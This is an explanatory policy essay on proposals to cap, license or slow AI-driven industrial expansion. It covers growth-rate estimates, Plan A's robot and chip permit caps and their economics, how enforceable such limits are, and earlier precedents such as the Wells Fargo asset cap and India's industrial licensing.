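# Proposals to license, cap or slow rapid automated industrial expansion

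## How fast automated industry could grow, and what a limit has to do

Automated industry is production in which AI systems and robots do nearly all the work, including making more machines. No country has it yet. A country that had it could expand its industrial workforce by building more machines, and its physical output might double every year or so, whereas manufacturing output in a rich country now takes decades to double. Researchers call this rapid, compounding growth an industrial explosion.

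Proposals to keep humans able to supervise such growth include caps on the number of robots, licences for firms run by AI, limits on electricity, and a legal duty to ensure every plant can be stopped. One proposal, the scenario "AI 2040: Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes a growth cap, a legal limit on how much a quantity may grow in a given period. How strict any of these rules would have to be depends on how fast industry would grow, and published forecasts of that speed differ by a factor of about twenty.

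### Why labour is the brake

A company that builds a second factory today has to staff it, and people can't be copied quickly the way machines can. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, calls this the critical brake on physical production, because nobody can manufacture new workers, however cheap tools become. Extra factories would stand empty, so Americans consume about four-fifths of what they produce and spend most of the rest on replacing things that wear out. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, likewise argue that because labour has always complemented machines, an economy that keeps adding machines eventually runs short of people to work them.

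If a robot can do a factory worker's job, the supply of workers no longer limits industrial growth, because factories can make more robots. Binder gives the example of a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour, and so earns back its price in about six weeks. Industry would still take much longer than that to double, because the robot also needs a building, a power supply, steel and motors, and the plants that make those have to double too.

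A simple formula shows what sets the pace. Treat the whole economy as one industry that makes its own equipment:

growth rate = (share of output reinvested × yearly output per unit of capital) − depreciation

Capital means factories, machines and infrastructure, and depreciation is the fraction of it that wears out each year. Suppose $100 of capital yields $50 of output a year and depreciation is 8%. These numbers are illustrative, though close to those of US manufacturing. If people reinvest a fifth of the output, capital grows by 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.08, or 2% a year. If they reinvest all of it, capital grows by 42% a year. The difference comes entirely from the share reinvested, and automation matters because it makes reinvesting all the output worthwhile.

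The doubling time for a steady, continuously compounding growth rate is 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the rate. Growth of 2% a year gives a doubling time of about 35 years, and growth of 42% a year gives about 20 months. US manufacturing grew by 1.7% a year after inflation between 1997 and 2022, according to the US standards agency NIST (2024). At that rate, it doubles about every 41 years.

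### Two rough estimates

*The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) is a self-described rough research note for Forethought. Davidson and Hadshar tried two ways of estimating how fast automated industry could grow.

Davidson and Hadshar begin by comparing what factories produce in a year with what the factories themselves are worth. For US manufacturing in 2022, they give $2.6 billion in output and $5.4 billion in capital, but both figures should be in trillions. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) series puts manufacturing value added for that year at $2.668 trillion, and CEIC's *United States NIPA 2023*, which reproduces the Bureau's capital data, puts the stock of manufacturing capital at $5.464 trillion. The error doesn't affect the ratio, and at that pace factories produce their own value in about two years. Their summary table also inverts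 the fraction, which should be capital divided by yearly output, as in their worked example. Continuous reinvestment would shorten the doubling time to about 1.4 years before wear, or 1.7 years with wear at 8% a year.

Davidson and Hadshar make several adjustments to get from two years to "roughly 1 year or less". They account for the time it takes to build a complex factory and for people's current share of production costs, about half, but also for automated plants being able to run day and night. They then allow for AI direction making the same equipment two to four times as productive. That last adjustment accounts for most of the reduction, and it is a guess about systems nobody has observed.

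Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how soon a humanoid robot could pay for its own construction. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times the hours at twice the average productivity would be worth $240,000 a year. It would cost about $100,000, so it would pay for itself in five months. But that cost assumes rented space in existing factories. Doubling the robot population would require new factories, and building them quickly costs more. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to between one and two years, then lower it to about a year because AI would replace the human thinking that now goes into making robots. They trust this method less than their first. Their appendix concludes with a longer estimate of "a few years", compared with the "order of a year" in their main text.

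They also expect growth to speed up. Based on how costs have fallen in other industries, they think the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. As an upper bound, they cite fruit fly populations, which can double in days, and rat populations, which can double in about six weeks. The flies are proof that fast self-copying is physically possible, but they give little indication of when engineers could match it. Even so, a rule designed for yearly doublings might not suit the following decade.

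### Binder's tables

A ratio for manufacturing alone leaves out the mines, power stations and roads that factories depend on. Binder puts them back with input-output tables, a method the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s, which record what every industry buys from every other. The most recent detailed US set covers 402 industries in 2017. Binder's technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), works with 398 of them, adds the equipment each one holds and how quickly it wears out, and replaces human workers with two new industries, robots and computing. The calculation then looks for the mix of industries that can reproduce itself fastest:

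(I − A − D)x = gBx

Here x is the output of each industry and I is the identity matrix. For each dollar of an industry's output, A gives the inputs used up, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the stock of capital needed. The left side is the output that remains after inputs and replacement. The right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. With only one industry, the equation reduces to the formula above with everything reinvested.

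Binder's headline is that output could double roughly every year, with no new technology beyond the automation itself. The result depends on what goes into the sum. These are the doubling times, in years, that follow from Binder's growth rates:

| Included in the calculation | Plants on today's hours | Plants staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 |
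| Plus costlier mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 |
| Plus construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Plus consumption of part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 |

The "about a year" figure describes an economy that runs its plants day and night and consumes almost nothing. Binder's essay gives 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output, which is close to the result of halving the around-the-clock rate in the second row. The last row, where a standard economic model of saving sets the split between consumption and investment, is slower still. All of these rates are extraordinary by historical standards, and the result does not seem to be specific to the United States. Across 16 rich countries with usable data, the average was 1.3 years assuming free labour, with Germany slowest at 1.8.

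Raising the cost of robots and chips would slow growth more than Binder's essay claims. The essay says that even a tenfold rise "would not impact the growth rate significantly", but in the technical tables, making robot bodies ten times as expensive and needing ten times as much computing lengthens the doubling time from 1.2 to 2.1 years on today's hours. Growth would still be far from stopping, so a tax on robots would have to be enormous to do what a cap on their number could do directly.

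The first few years would be slower because today's economy doesn't produce the fastest-growing mix of goods. Machinery is about 1% of US output and would be 17% in that mix. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder models the changeover with living standards held at today's level. In the model, machinery and metals output doubles within months. Electricity and other utilities, which are already large and expensive to expand, take 4.3 years to double if plants keep today's operating hours, then only about two more to double again. If plants run around the clock, the first doubling takes 2.4 years, or about four with construction delays. The number of robots passes 20 million around the fourth year and reaches the hundreds of millions by the eighth.

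This sequence may be more useful than the final growth rate to anyone designing a limit. It suggests that regulators would have a few years to act while the sector is still small. It also suggests monitoring machine-tool production as well as electricity, because a regulator who watched only electricity would see the surge after it had already happened in machine tools.

### The case for slower growth

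Most economists expect much slower growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, forecasters with strong track records and the general public for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper. The median respondent in each group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5% a year, doubling every 28 years. The researchers then asked about a "rapid" scenario, in which by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can help in any home or factory in the world. Under that scenario, expert forecasts rose to around 4%, a doubling every 18 years, while the economists forecast 3.5%.

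The average economist among these forecasters gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. But the group explained its forecasts by citing slow adoption, an ageing population, policy responses, possible shortages of infrastructure and the record of earlier technologies. Karger and colleagues found that experts' forecasts differed mainly because they disagreed about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and less because they disagreed about how soon it would arrive.

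Part of the gap between the survey's forecasts and Binder's comes from what they measure. Binder counts physical output and deliberately avoids converting it into GDP, because goods that machines make in vast quantities become cheap and then count for little in GDP. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that American farming once employed most of the workforce but fell to less than one per cent of GDP while its productivity soared. The premises also differ. Even in the survey's rapid scenario, experts expected 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050, which doesn't fit a world where robots do nearly all the work. The survey is good evidence that experts doubt full automation will arrive and spread quickly, but weaker evidence about what would follow if it did.

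The economists Jones and Tonetti pose a more direct challenge to Binder. They argue in a preliminary paper that even when machines do most tasks, the tasks still left to slowly improving human labour limit output. Binder replies that this limit would take effect late. If people had to keep one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. This assumes that the displaced workers can learn the remaining task. But 20-fold growth is only a little over four doublings, so on Binder's own numbers the limit would start to matter within a decade.

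Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, accept that AI is transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, for example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. Two of them argued earlier, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), that even electricity and the internet count as "normal" technologies in this sense. The three offer no growth rate for robot factories, and their view seems most persuasive for hospitals, courts and existing companies. It is less clear what would slow an autonomous firm (a business whose decisions AI makes with few or no humans directing it) built from scratch on an empty site. Such a firm would have few established practices to change. The remaining constraints would mostly be permits,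 grid connections and safety rules, which a government can remove. Kapoor and colleagues want to redesign some of these constraints, though they grant that slowing change can provide valuable time.

Governments can write a rule without settling this dispute. If the economists are right, a cap of, say, 20% a year would never bind, and its main cost would be measuring growth. But firms would have to pay for licences and mandatory human officers however slowly industry grew.

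### Why speed strains oversight

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that faster technological change causes trouble because people and institutions do not speed up with their machines. If everything sped up together, little would change. They compare the problem to a century of technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. The law also requires some delays. The US Food and Drug Administration must give at least 15 days' notice of its advisory meetings, which may be why its meeting on the Pfizer vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

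If a regulator takes two years to write a rule for factories and the industry doubles every year, the industry will be four times as large when the rule is finished as when work on it began. Official statistics would lag further behind. The US government runs the survey behind Binder's tables every five years and takes years more to compile the results, which is why a 2026 estimate rests on 2017 data. Output that doubles every year would grow 32-fold between surveys. If the number of robots grew from 20 million to hundreds of millions in four years, as in Binder's scenario, and the number of inspectors stayed the same, there would be at least ten times as many machines per inspector.

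### What makes a limit enforceable

A limit is enforceable if it holds even when breaking it is profitable, and breaking a limit on automated industry would be very profitable. Whether a limit is enforceable depends on the answers to four questions.

To enforce a limit, regulators must be able to count what it covers, and "robots" are hard to define. Davidson and Hadshar expect self-copying industry to consist of many kinds of machine spread across many factories, few of which could copy themselves alone, and Binder's automated workforce includes mechanical arms, cranes and self-driving excavators. A law that counted only humanoid robots would miss most of this industry. Small exemptions are also risky, because a self-reproducing sector can grow quickly from a small investment. In a simplified version of Binder's model, investing just 0.1% of GDP a year in such a sector still doubles the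 whole economy's output in about twelve years.

Inspectors would need to find a breach quickly, because the excess grows while they look. An undeclared plant that expands freely with a one-year doubling time is 41% larger after six months and four times as large after two years. Annual audits, which are ordinary practice in accounting, would be slow here because the plant could double in size between them.

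Stopping the expansion requires both legal authority and a physical means, such as cutting the power or withholding the chips. A fine may not be enough, because a firm that earns back the price of its robots in six weeks can treat most fines as a cost of doing business.

Binder compares two countries of equal size, one that reinvests everything and one that reinvests half. After two years, the first has about twice the output of the second. A firm or country that keeps to a limit while its rivals do not falls behind in the same way, and Binder expects restricted production to move to wherever it is allowed.

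### Where a limit can act

A rule can take hold at seven points, and Binder's estimates give some idea of what each would do to growth.

| Point | What a rule would restrict | Bearing on growth |
|---|---|---|
| Output | How much a firm, sector or country produces | Limits the growth itself, but across hundreds of industries and with late statistics |
| Machines | The number of robots or other automated equipment | Robot-making is only about 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, so a cap could stay narrow if the definition held |
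| Power | Electricity supply or new connections | The slowest of the essential sectors to expand |
| Chips | Compute, the computing power that runs AI | Data centres are about 0.5% of output in that mix, yet every automated worker depends on them |
| Firms | Who may operate a business run by AI | Controls entry, and gives the regulator something to revoke |
| People | How much one accountable officer, a named human with the duty and power to refuse, may supervise | Brings back the human brake, as tightly as the ratio of officers to plants allows |
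| Switches | Whether a plant or data centre may run without a means for others to stop it | Does not slow growth, but makes stopping possible |

Of the items in the table, chips give a regulator the most leverage per unit counted. Compute is often measured in H100-equivalents, each the capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip. Under Binder's central assumption, a server with eight H100s replaces about 130 workers, or roughly 16 per chip, so a million H100-equivalents would replace about 16 million workers. That figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a regulator who used it to set a cap on chips could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction.

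## Caps on the growth of robots, chips and output

Under Plan A, governments would cap robots and chips together, sell permits to own them, and pay most of the money to citizens. No government has adopted any of this. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* announcement says the scenario describes what its researchers think should happen, not what will. *What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026) reports that five of them put the chance of Plan A happening at between 3% and 15%. The scenario's figures come from the researchers' own economic model, so they illustrate how such a cap might operate but are not evidence that it would work.

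### How Plan A's cap would work

In the scenario, the United States and China make a deal on AI, and most other countries join them in a body called the Consortium. AI-run industry then starts growing fast enough to threaten the deal. Scott Alexander, a blogger who rewrote some sections of the scenario, explains why in *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). If the American and Chinese economies started at the same size and grew by 150% and 100% a year, the American economy would be nine times as large as China's after ten years. Unmonitored factories could also make biological weapons.

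The Consortium countries therefore confine AI-run industry to special economic zones, which all of them monitor much as they monitor data centres. The zones make counting easier because inspectors can watch their boundaries and entrances instead of a whole country. But many ordinary factories already use some AI, so a real law would need to set how automated a plant can be before it must move into a zone.

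The caps would allow the United States 80 million robots and 5 billion H100-equivalents in 2032. Steel for Fuel's *The robots are coming* estimates that about five million industrial robots are now in service worldwide. Together the caps allow about 62 H100-equivalents per robot, and Binder's central assumption is that each H100-equivalent replaces about 16 workers. Even if that estimate is 100 times too high, every robot would have ten workers' worth of computing behind it. The robot cap would therefore be the one that limits physical industry, while the chip cap would mostly restrict AI doing research and office work.

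Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* describes governments auctioning the permits. A firm buying a robot must also buy a permit for it, which costs around $200,000 in 2032. Firms can trade permits, so a firm that can earn $250,000 from a permit can buy one from a firm that would earn only $150,000. The permitted robots therefore go to the firms that can earn the most from them.

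Most of the fees then go to the public. Hamamoto reports that every American adult receives $45,000 in 2032 and about $1 million in 2035, in 2025 dollars. People elsewhere receive an average of $1,200 in 2032 and $9,000 in 2035, a disparity that the AI Futures Project calls a concession to political reality and does not defend as fair. Astral Codex Ten gives different figures, rising from $25,000 in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035. The AI Futures Project was still revising the scenario in late September 2026, so some of these differences may come from different versions.

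Even under the cap, American output grows by about 50% in 2032, then by a little over 80% a year from 2033 to 2039.

### Fourfold growth or one doubling

In the scenario's own text, from July 2026, the Consortium countries cap "total robot and compute production at 'only' 4x annual growth", which is two doublings a year, or one every six months. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, incorrectly describe the cap as one doubling a year.

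The single doubling may refer to output. An economy that grows 85% in a year nearly doubles, and Thomas Larsen, who led the project, speaks of GDP doubling within a year on the podcast Reserve's *Buying Into the Singularity*. Actual compute in the scenario also seems to grow more slowly than the ceiling allows. Hamamoto gives a world total of 60 billion H100-equivalents in 2034. Even if the United States' 5 billion in 2032 had been every chip on Earth, compute would have grown about 3.5-fold a year.

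A cap of fourfold growth a year is very loose. In Binder's model, the number of robots roughly doubles each year once it has passed 20 million, so the cap would rarely, if ever, constrain that economy. It binds in Plan A only because Plan A expects firms to want even faster growth. The cap would also do little for a regulator who needs two years to write a rule, because the number of robots could grow 16-fold in that time. Keeping industry within reach of human supervision would require a far lower cap.

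Robot production is now far below the ceiling. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that production doubles about every three years, averaged across types of robot, and estimates that about 16,000 humanoids were made in 2025. At that pace, humanoid production would take 37 years to reach 80 million a year, compared with about six years if it quadrupled annually.

### Slower targets

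In 2023 Cleo Nardo proposed on the forum LessWrong that the largest AI training runs should grow by no more than 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so the limit is a factor of 10^0.2, or growth of about 58% a year. At that rate, the largest training runs would double in size every 18 months.

The linear-automation proposal is stricter. It would let AI take over a fixed amount of the economy each year, between 0.4 and 0.6 percentage points, instead of setting a fixed rate.

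| Proposal | What it limits | Permitted pace | After ten years at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | Robots and compute | Fourfold a year | About a million times as much |
| 0.2 target | Computing used in the largest training run | 58% a year | 100 times as much |
| Linear automation | Share of the economy that AI has taken over | 0.4 to 0.6 points a year | 4 to 6 points higher |

Nardo's target would slow improvements in AI, but it would do little to slow an industrial explosion that had already begun. Once a firm had a model good enough to run a factory, it could copy the model and build more robots for it to control without training a larger model.

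Linear automation would slow industry more than any other target here. At the permitted pace, automating the whole economy would take 167 to 250 years. In Plan A, the share of labour done by AI and robots, weighted by economic value, rises from about 20% in 2032 to 85% in 2035, some 40 times as fast. A fixed annual amount also suits institutions that can absorb only so much change in a year. By contrast, under a ceiling of fourfold annual growth, a country that added 60 million robots in one year to reach 80 million could add 240 million the next.

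Bornstein and Bedi's 2026 model applies permit trading to AI computation to reward efficiency. A company that needs less computing than its allowance can sell the rest. This helps save energy, but it works against efforts to slow automated industry. If companies learned each year to do twice as much with the same computing, AI could do twice as much work each year under a fixed cap, and permit trading would give companies a financial incentive to make those gains. Robot permits have the same weakness, because a firm allowed only one more robot will want the most productive one it can build.

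### Fixing the price or fixing the number

A government could instead tax robots and let firms decide how many to buy. The economist Martin Weitzman compared the two approaches in "Prices vs. Quantities" (1974). If officials knew exactly what robots were worth to firms, they could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Because they don't, they have to choose which uncertainty to accept. A tax fixes the cost but leaves the number of robots uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

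Suppose officials expect firms to buy 80 million robots if each carries a $200,000 tax, and every further 10 million robots lowers the value of the next one by $5,000. If each robot turns out to be worth $50,000 more than expected, a cap of 80 million would keep the number the same, and the permit price would rise to $250,000. Under a tax fixed at $200,000, firms would buy 180 million. But if every further 10 million robots lowered the value by $50,000, firms paying the tax would buy only 10 million more than expected.

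Weitzman's result puts this in a formula:

expected advantage of a tax over a cap = σ²(c − b) / 2c²

Here c is how steeply the value of an extra robot falls as robots multiply, b is how steeply the harm from an extra robot rises, and σ² is the variance of the officials' error about the value. The formula assumes that both relationships are linear and that the error about value is unrelated to the harm. A tax does better than a cap when c is larger than b, and worse when c is smaller.

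In self-copying industry, the value of an additional robot probably falls slowly as the number of robots grows, at least over several years, because new robots can build the mines, power stations and factories that keep the next ones busy. If that value did not fall at all, a tax could not hold the number of robots at a chosen level. Robots would keep multiplying if they earned more than the tax and stop if they earned less.

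Whether each additional robot does more damage than the last depends on the harm in question. If the worry is lost wages, each may do about as much damage as the one before, and a tax would be adequate. The damage from poor supervision rises more steeply, because once inspectors have more plants than they can visit, every additional plant goes unwatched. Rapid growth also weakens the case for a tax. Economists often favour taxes on carbon dioxide partly because a single year's emissions barely change the total in the air, so officials can correct a mistake before it does much damage. If the number of robots quadrupled every year, three-quarters of them would be less than a year old, and one year's mistake could change the total several times over. For supervision, Weitzman's reasoning therefore favours a cap, although nobody has measured how steeply either the damage or the cost of limiting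 growth rises in automated industry.

### Whether $200,000 is too low

A robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock does 8,760 hours of work a year, worth about $263,000. Whether a $200,000 permit is cheap by comparison depends on how long it lasts.

If the permit is permanent, a firm that pays $200,000 for it and $30,000 for the robot earns its money back in under 11 months, before running costs. If running costs were $63,000 a year, the firm would clear $200,000 in each later year. Five years of such earnings come to $1 million before interest, so rival bidders ought to push the auction price well above $200,000.

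The price makes more sense if the firm has to buy a new permit every year. A yearly fee of $200,000 is about $23 for each hour the robot works, which leaves $7 an hour for the machine, electricity, computing and repairs.

But 80 million robots would push the wage below $30. Working around the clock, each robot would do the hours of about four full-time employees, so together they would supply as much labour as some 340 million people, twice the American workforce of about 170 million. Cheaper labour would make permits cheaper too. Bidders would also know that the government might issue four times as many permits the next year. If a robot's earnings halved every year, a permanent permit that brought in $200,000 in its first year would bring in no more than $400,000 in total. On the other hand, a robot twice as productive as a person would be worth twice as much. On balance, $200,000 seems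 low for a permanent permit and about right for a yearly one.

### Whether permits could pay for the dividend

In *How to fund UBI by taxing consumption VAT*, Santens estimates that the United States has about 320 million citizens and permanent residents. Santens's separate payment calculations for adults and children imply that about 250 million are adults. Paying each adult $45,000 would cost around $11 trillion a year, compared with a current federal budget of about $7 trillion.

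At $200,000 each, robot permits alone could raise that much, depending on the terms:

| Terms of the permit | Permits sold in 2032 | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly, for every robot | 80 million | $16 trillion |
| Permanent, with numbers quadrupling | 60 million | $12 trillion |
| Permanent, with numbers only doubling | 40 million | $8 trillion |

Chip permits at a yearly fee of $1,000 per H100-equivalent would bring in another $5 trillion. The 2032 dividend is therefore affordable on the scenario's figures, provided the government auctions the permits rather than giving them free to existing firms. But yearly fees of $16 trillion would take about three-quarters of what 80 million robots could earn at $30 an hour, and a larger share if wages fell.

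The later dividends are harder to believe. A payment of $1 million to each adult in 2035 would cost $250 trillion. If American output were $50 trillion in 2032 and then grew by 80% a year, it would reach about $290 trillion in 2035, and the dividend would take 86% of it. The $1.6 million dividend that Astral Codex Ten reports would cost more than the country produced. Recipients could invest much of the money, so a large dividend need not stop growth. Adjusting for prices is difficult when automation makes most goods very cheap and land more expensive. Hamamoto notes that the scenario presents its figures as uncertain and is confident only that AI will transform the economy.

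The policy researcher Séb Krier, quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, rejects the assumption of very fast adoption and doubts that companies forced to share their research would remain as profitable as the plan requires. If adoption is slow, firms will bid little for permits and the dividend will be small, although fewer people will have lost their jobs. Krier's doubt about profits is a weaker objection to permits than to a tax on AI companies, because competition can eliminate the profit from a better algorithm but not the value of permits when the law limits their number.

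The dividend would also change who wants the cap and how high they want it. In Hamamoto's figures, the share of Americans with jobs falls from 52% in 2033 to 17% in 2038, so most households would come to rely on permit revenue. In the first example above, where the value of a robot falls slowly, tripling the cap to 240 million would raise yearly revenue from $16 trillion to almost $29 trillion. Voters would have a good reason to demand that increase, regardless of what the inspectors thought. If the value fell steeply, a tighter cap would bring in more revenue. In both cases, the cap that raises the most money would have little to do with how many robots people can supervise.

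### What counts as a robot

Manufacturers made about 570,000 robot arms, 16 million drones and 33 million wheeled robots in 2025, as well as the 16,000 humanoids, according to Epoch AI. If the law covered all of these machines, the count would pass 80 million in about 20 months at that rate, and most of them would have little to do with automated industry. A law covering only humanoids would exclude robot arms, however.

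Firms would also design machines to fit the definition. Binder points out that simple mechanical grippers can do a great deal when a capable AI controls them, which leaves designers a lot of freedom. Steel for Fuel puts the price of an industrial arm below $20,000, so a permit would cost ten times as much. A manufacturer could mount ten arms on one base and apply for a single permit.

Regulators could instead charge by capacity, for example by the total power of a machine's motors, so that ten arms on one base would incur the same fee as ten separate arms. They could also count components such as high-precision reducers, the gearboxes that let a motor move a joint slowly and exactly. Epoch AI estimates that the supply of reducers currently limits humanoid production to about 500,000 a year, so a regulator who tracked them would detect many robots before they were assembled. But Epoch AI expects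 that bottleneck to ease as suppliers expand, and a $200,000 permit would give manufacturers a strong incentive to design joints without reducers.

The zones offer a better answer than any definition, because inspectors at the gate could record the electricity, steel and machinery going in and the goods coming out, whatever the machines inside looked like. A firm that hid half its robots would still have to account for the electricity they used. This works only while unpermitted automation stays inside the zones, and robots in ordinary factories elsewhere would be the easiest to hide.

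### Gaming the indicators

A cap on output or on automation's share of the economy doesn't require a definition of a robot, but it depends on economic statistics that firms can influence. Linear automation is especially exposed because officials would have to decide how much of the economy AI had taken over. A company could keep a few employees to press an approval button and report that people still did the work. It could also sell its automated output to its own subsidiary at a very low price to make the automated part of the business look small.

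The figures could be misleading even if nobody cheated. Mass-produced goods count for little in GDP, so a rule based on automation's share of GDP would be weakest when physical growth was fastest.

Output can even fall as a firm automates. *Can an increase in productivity cause a decrease in production?* (2024) models a firm whose automation technology steadily improves. When the technology passes a certain threshold, the firm replaces its human workers, and its profit rises while its output drops substantially. Output recovers and passes its old level only if the technology keeps improving. The author concedes that the model is too simple to describe a real economy quantitatively. In the scenario it describes, though, a regulator who monitored only output would become less concerned just as the firm replaced its workers.

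Physical counts are harder to fake than prices, especially when several counts can be checked against each other. A firm can misreport its staff, but it would have trouble hiding robots, chips, electricity use and shipments while keeping all four figures consistent. Officials could use economic figures to decide where to look and base the legal limit on the number of machines.

### Dividing the cap between countries

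Each simple rule for dividing a world cap on robots among countries would favour some of them. According to BISI's *Evaluating China’s AI ambitions under the 15th Five Year Plan* (2026), China has more than two million industrial robots and accounts for 54% of world demand. If countries received permits in proportion to the robots they already had, China would start with about 40% of the world total, and the United States would object. It would also object to equal permits per person, because China would get about 330 million robots if the United States got 80 million.

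A cap that lets every country grow at the same rate preserves whatever lead existed on the first day. Each country would therefore have a reason to build as many robots as it could before the starting count. Negotiators could reduce that incentive by using figures from an earlier year, though they would have to agree on the year.

Letting countries trade permits would help in principle. A country could sell the permits it did not need, so the initial division would have more effect on which countries were paid than on where the robots worked. Trade would work poorly between military rivals, because a government that feared a larger neighbour would not want to sell it the means to grow. It might work better for poorer countries, which could sell part of their allowance to fund a larger dividend than the $1,200 the scenario gives their people.

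In the scenario, the international robot cap is in force by 2032. If robots displaced many American workers before then, Congress might face pressure to pass a national cap while China felt much less need for one. Doing so would give up what American negotiators meant to trade. The international cap is partly meant to stop countries from rebuilding chip factories quickly if the wider AI deal collapses. That danger is small while robots are few, so negotiators could leave robots out of the first agreement and add them a year or two later, without delaying the limits on chips.

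### Forgone output

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, told Semafor that its researchers are "not exactly de-growthers" and that people can enjoy abundance only if they avoid the risks. In the scenario, world output grows about 200-fold during the 2030s despite the limits, according to a footnote that a reader quoted under the project's announcement.

When growth is that fast, the harm from a cap is easiest to understand as a delay. An economy growing by 150% a year would become 200 times as large in just under six years. If a cap held growth to 80% a year, that would take nine years. A delay of about three years is short by the standards of economic history, but it would matter to someone waiting for a cure that the faster economy would have found.

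The permit price gives a continuing measure of the loss caused by the cap. A firm that pays $200,000 a year for the right to use one more robot expects the robot to produce at least that much beyond its other costs. If the cap kept out another 80 million robots, and the value of each additional one fell steadily from $200,000 to nothing, the country would forgo about $8 trillion a year. Legislators could weigh that figure against the risks and raise or lower the cap. A ban or a long queue for licences would cause a similar loss, but there would be no permit price from which to estimate it.

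If growth is slower, a loose cap reduces output very little. RAND, the American research organisation, compared a world where AI only assists people with one where it can replace workers completely. Annual GDP growth was higher in the second world, by an average of 3.8 percentage points and a median of 2.6. RAND treats this as an upper bound because it assumes that the AI is safe and works. Over ten years, 3.8 points of extra growth would make an economy more than 40% larger. Linear automation could prevent much of that gain, whereas a fourfold ceiling on robots would probably prevent none of it, because an economy growing by a few per cent a year would never reach the ceiling.

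## What earlier caps on firms and industries did

No government has capped automated industry, so the best evidence comes from limits on ordinary firms. The United States froze the size of one bank, India required companies to get a licence before building a factory, and China capped its aluminium smelting capacity. The American and Chinese caps held domestically, although Chinese companies later built smelters abroad. India's government used licences to decide who could build, but the country's industry kept growing.

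### One bank, frozen in size

In February 2018, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, barred Wells Fargo, then the country's third-largest lender, from growing. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed caps growth at Wells Fargo over sham accounts, other consumer abuses* (2018) gives the limit as $1.95 trillion, the bank's total assets at the end of 2017. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing all the main risks. It could keep taking deposits and lending as long as its total assets stayed within the limit. Keller, Nasiripour and Hamilton (2018), in *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo*, reported that Fed officials considered the sanction unprecedented.

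The rule takes up one paragraph of the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018). Each quarter, the bank's average assets over that quarter and the one before had to stay at or below the end-2017 figure. Both numbers came from a form the bank already filed. Because the test used averages, the bank couldn't pass it by selling assets on the last day of a quarter and buying them back the next morning. The figures also included subsidiaries, so moving loans around inside the company wouldn't have helped it comply. The bank could exceed the limit only with the Fed's prior written approval.

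The cap put pressure on Wells Fargo to fix its management, although total assets had little to do with the sham accounts. The order gave the bank 60 days to submit plans for stronger board oversight and for a risk department independent of the business it monitored. The Fed had to accept the plans, the bank had to carry them out, and outside experts acceptable to the Fed had to review the results. The bank also agreed to replace four directors by the end of the year.

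Kerber (2018), in *Fed puts brakes on Wells Fargo when bank needs to step on gas*, reported that the bank planned to make room under the cap by trimming its trading assets and turning away some deposits from financial institutions and businesses. It expected to lose $300 million to $400 million in profit, less than 2%. That forecast is a poor guide to the full cost, because the bank made it when the first outside review was due by the end of September 2018. The Federal Reserve's *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order* (2025) came on 30 May 2025, more than seven years after the cap began. Michael Barr, a Fed governor quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025), credited the bank's managers, its board and strict supervision. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the rest of the case in March 2026.

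The Fed had a much easier job capping Wells Fargo than a regulator of automated industry would have. It was watching one company, whose business its supervisors already knew and whose accounts already included the figure it wanted to cap. The cap did not apply to other banks, so they could take the customers Wells Fargo turned away. A similar order against one automated firm might force that firm to improve its management, but it would do little to slow an industrial explosion.

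The dollar limit would also need changing. It never rose with prices, so inflation tightened it slightly every year. If automation made factories and machines cheaper each year, the limit would loosen instead, because a firm could own more of them for the same total value.

### Permission to build in India

India's Industries (Development and Regulation) Act of 1951 required manufacturers in any key industry to get a licence before opening a factory, significantly expanding one, starting a new product line or moving (Aghion, Burgess and colleagues, 2008, *The Unequal Effects of Liberalization*). Officials could then assign firms production targets from the national plan.

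Critics of this system, known as the License Raj, complained of long delays, favours for well-connected companies, and licences that firms obtained to keep rivals out and never used. Aghion and colleagues did not measure any of these. Unused licences harm competition, but they do not cause output to exceed a cap, because an unbuilt factory produces nothing. Delay and favouritism would matter more under a cap on automated industry, since a licence to expand would be worth so much.

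India dismantled its industrial licensing system in two main steps. Rajiv Gandhi's government ended licensing for about a third of industries in 1985, and Narasimha Rao's ended it for about half in 1991, during a balance-of-payments crisis. The 1991 policy kept some licences for reasons including security, safety and the environment, and about a tenth of industries still needed them in 1997.

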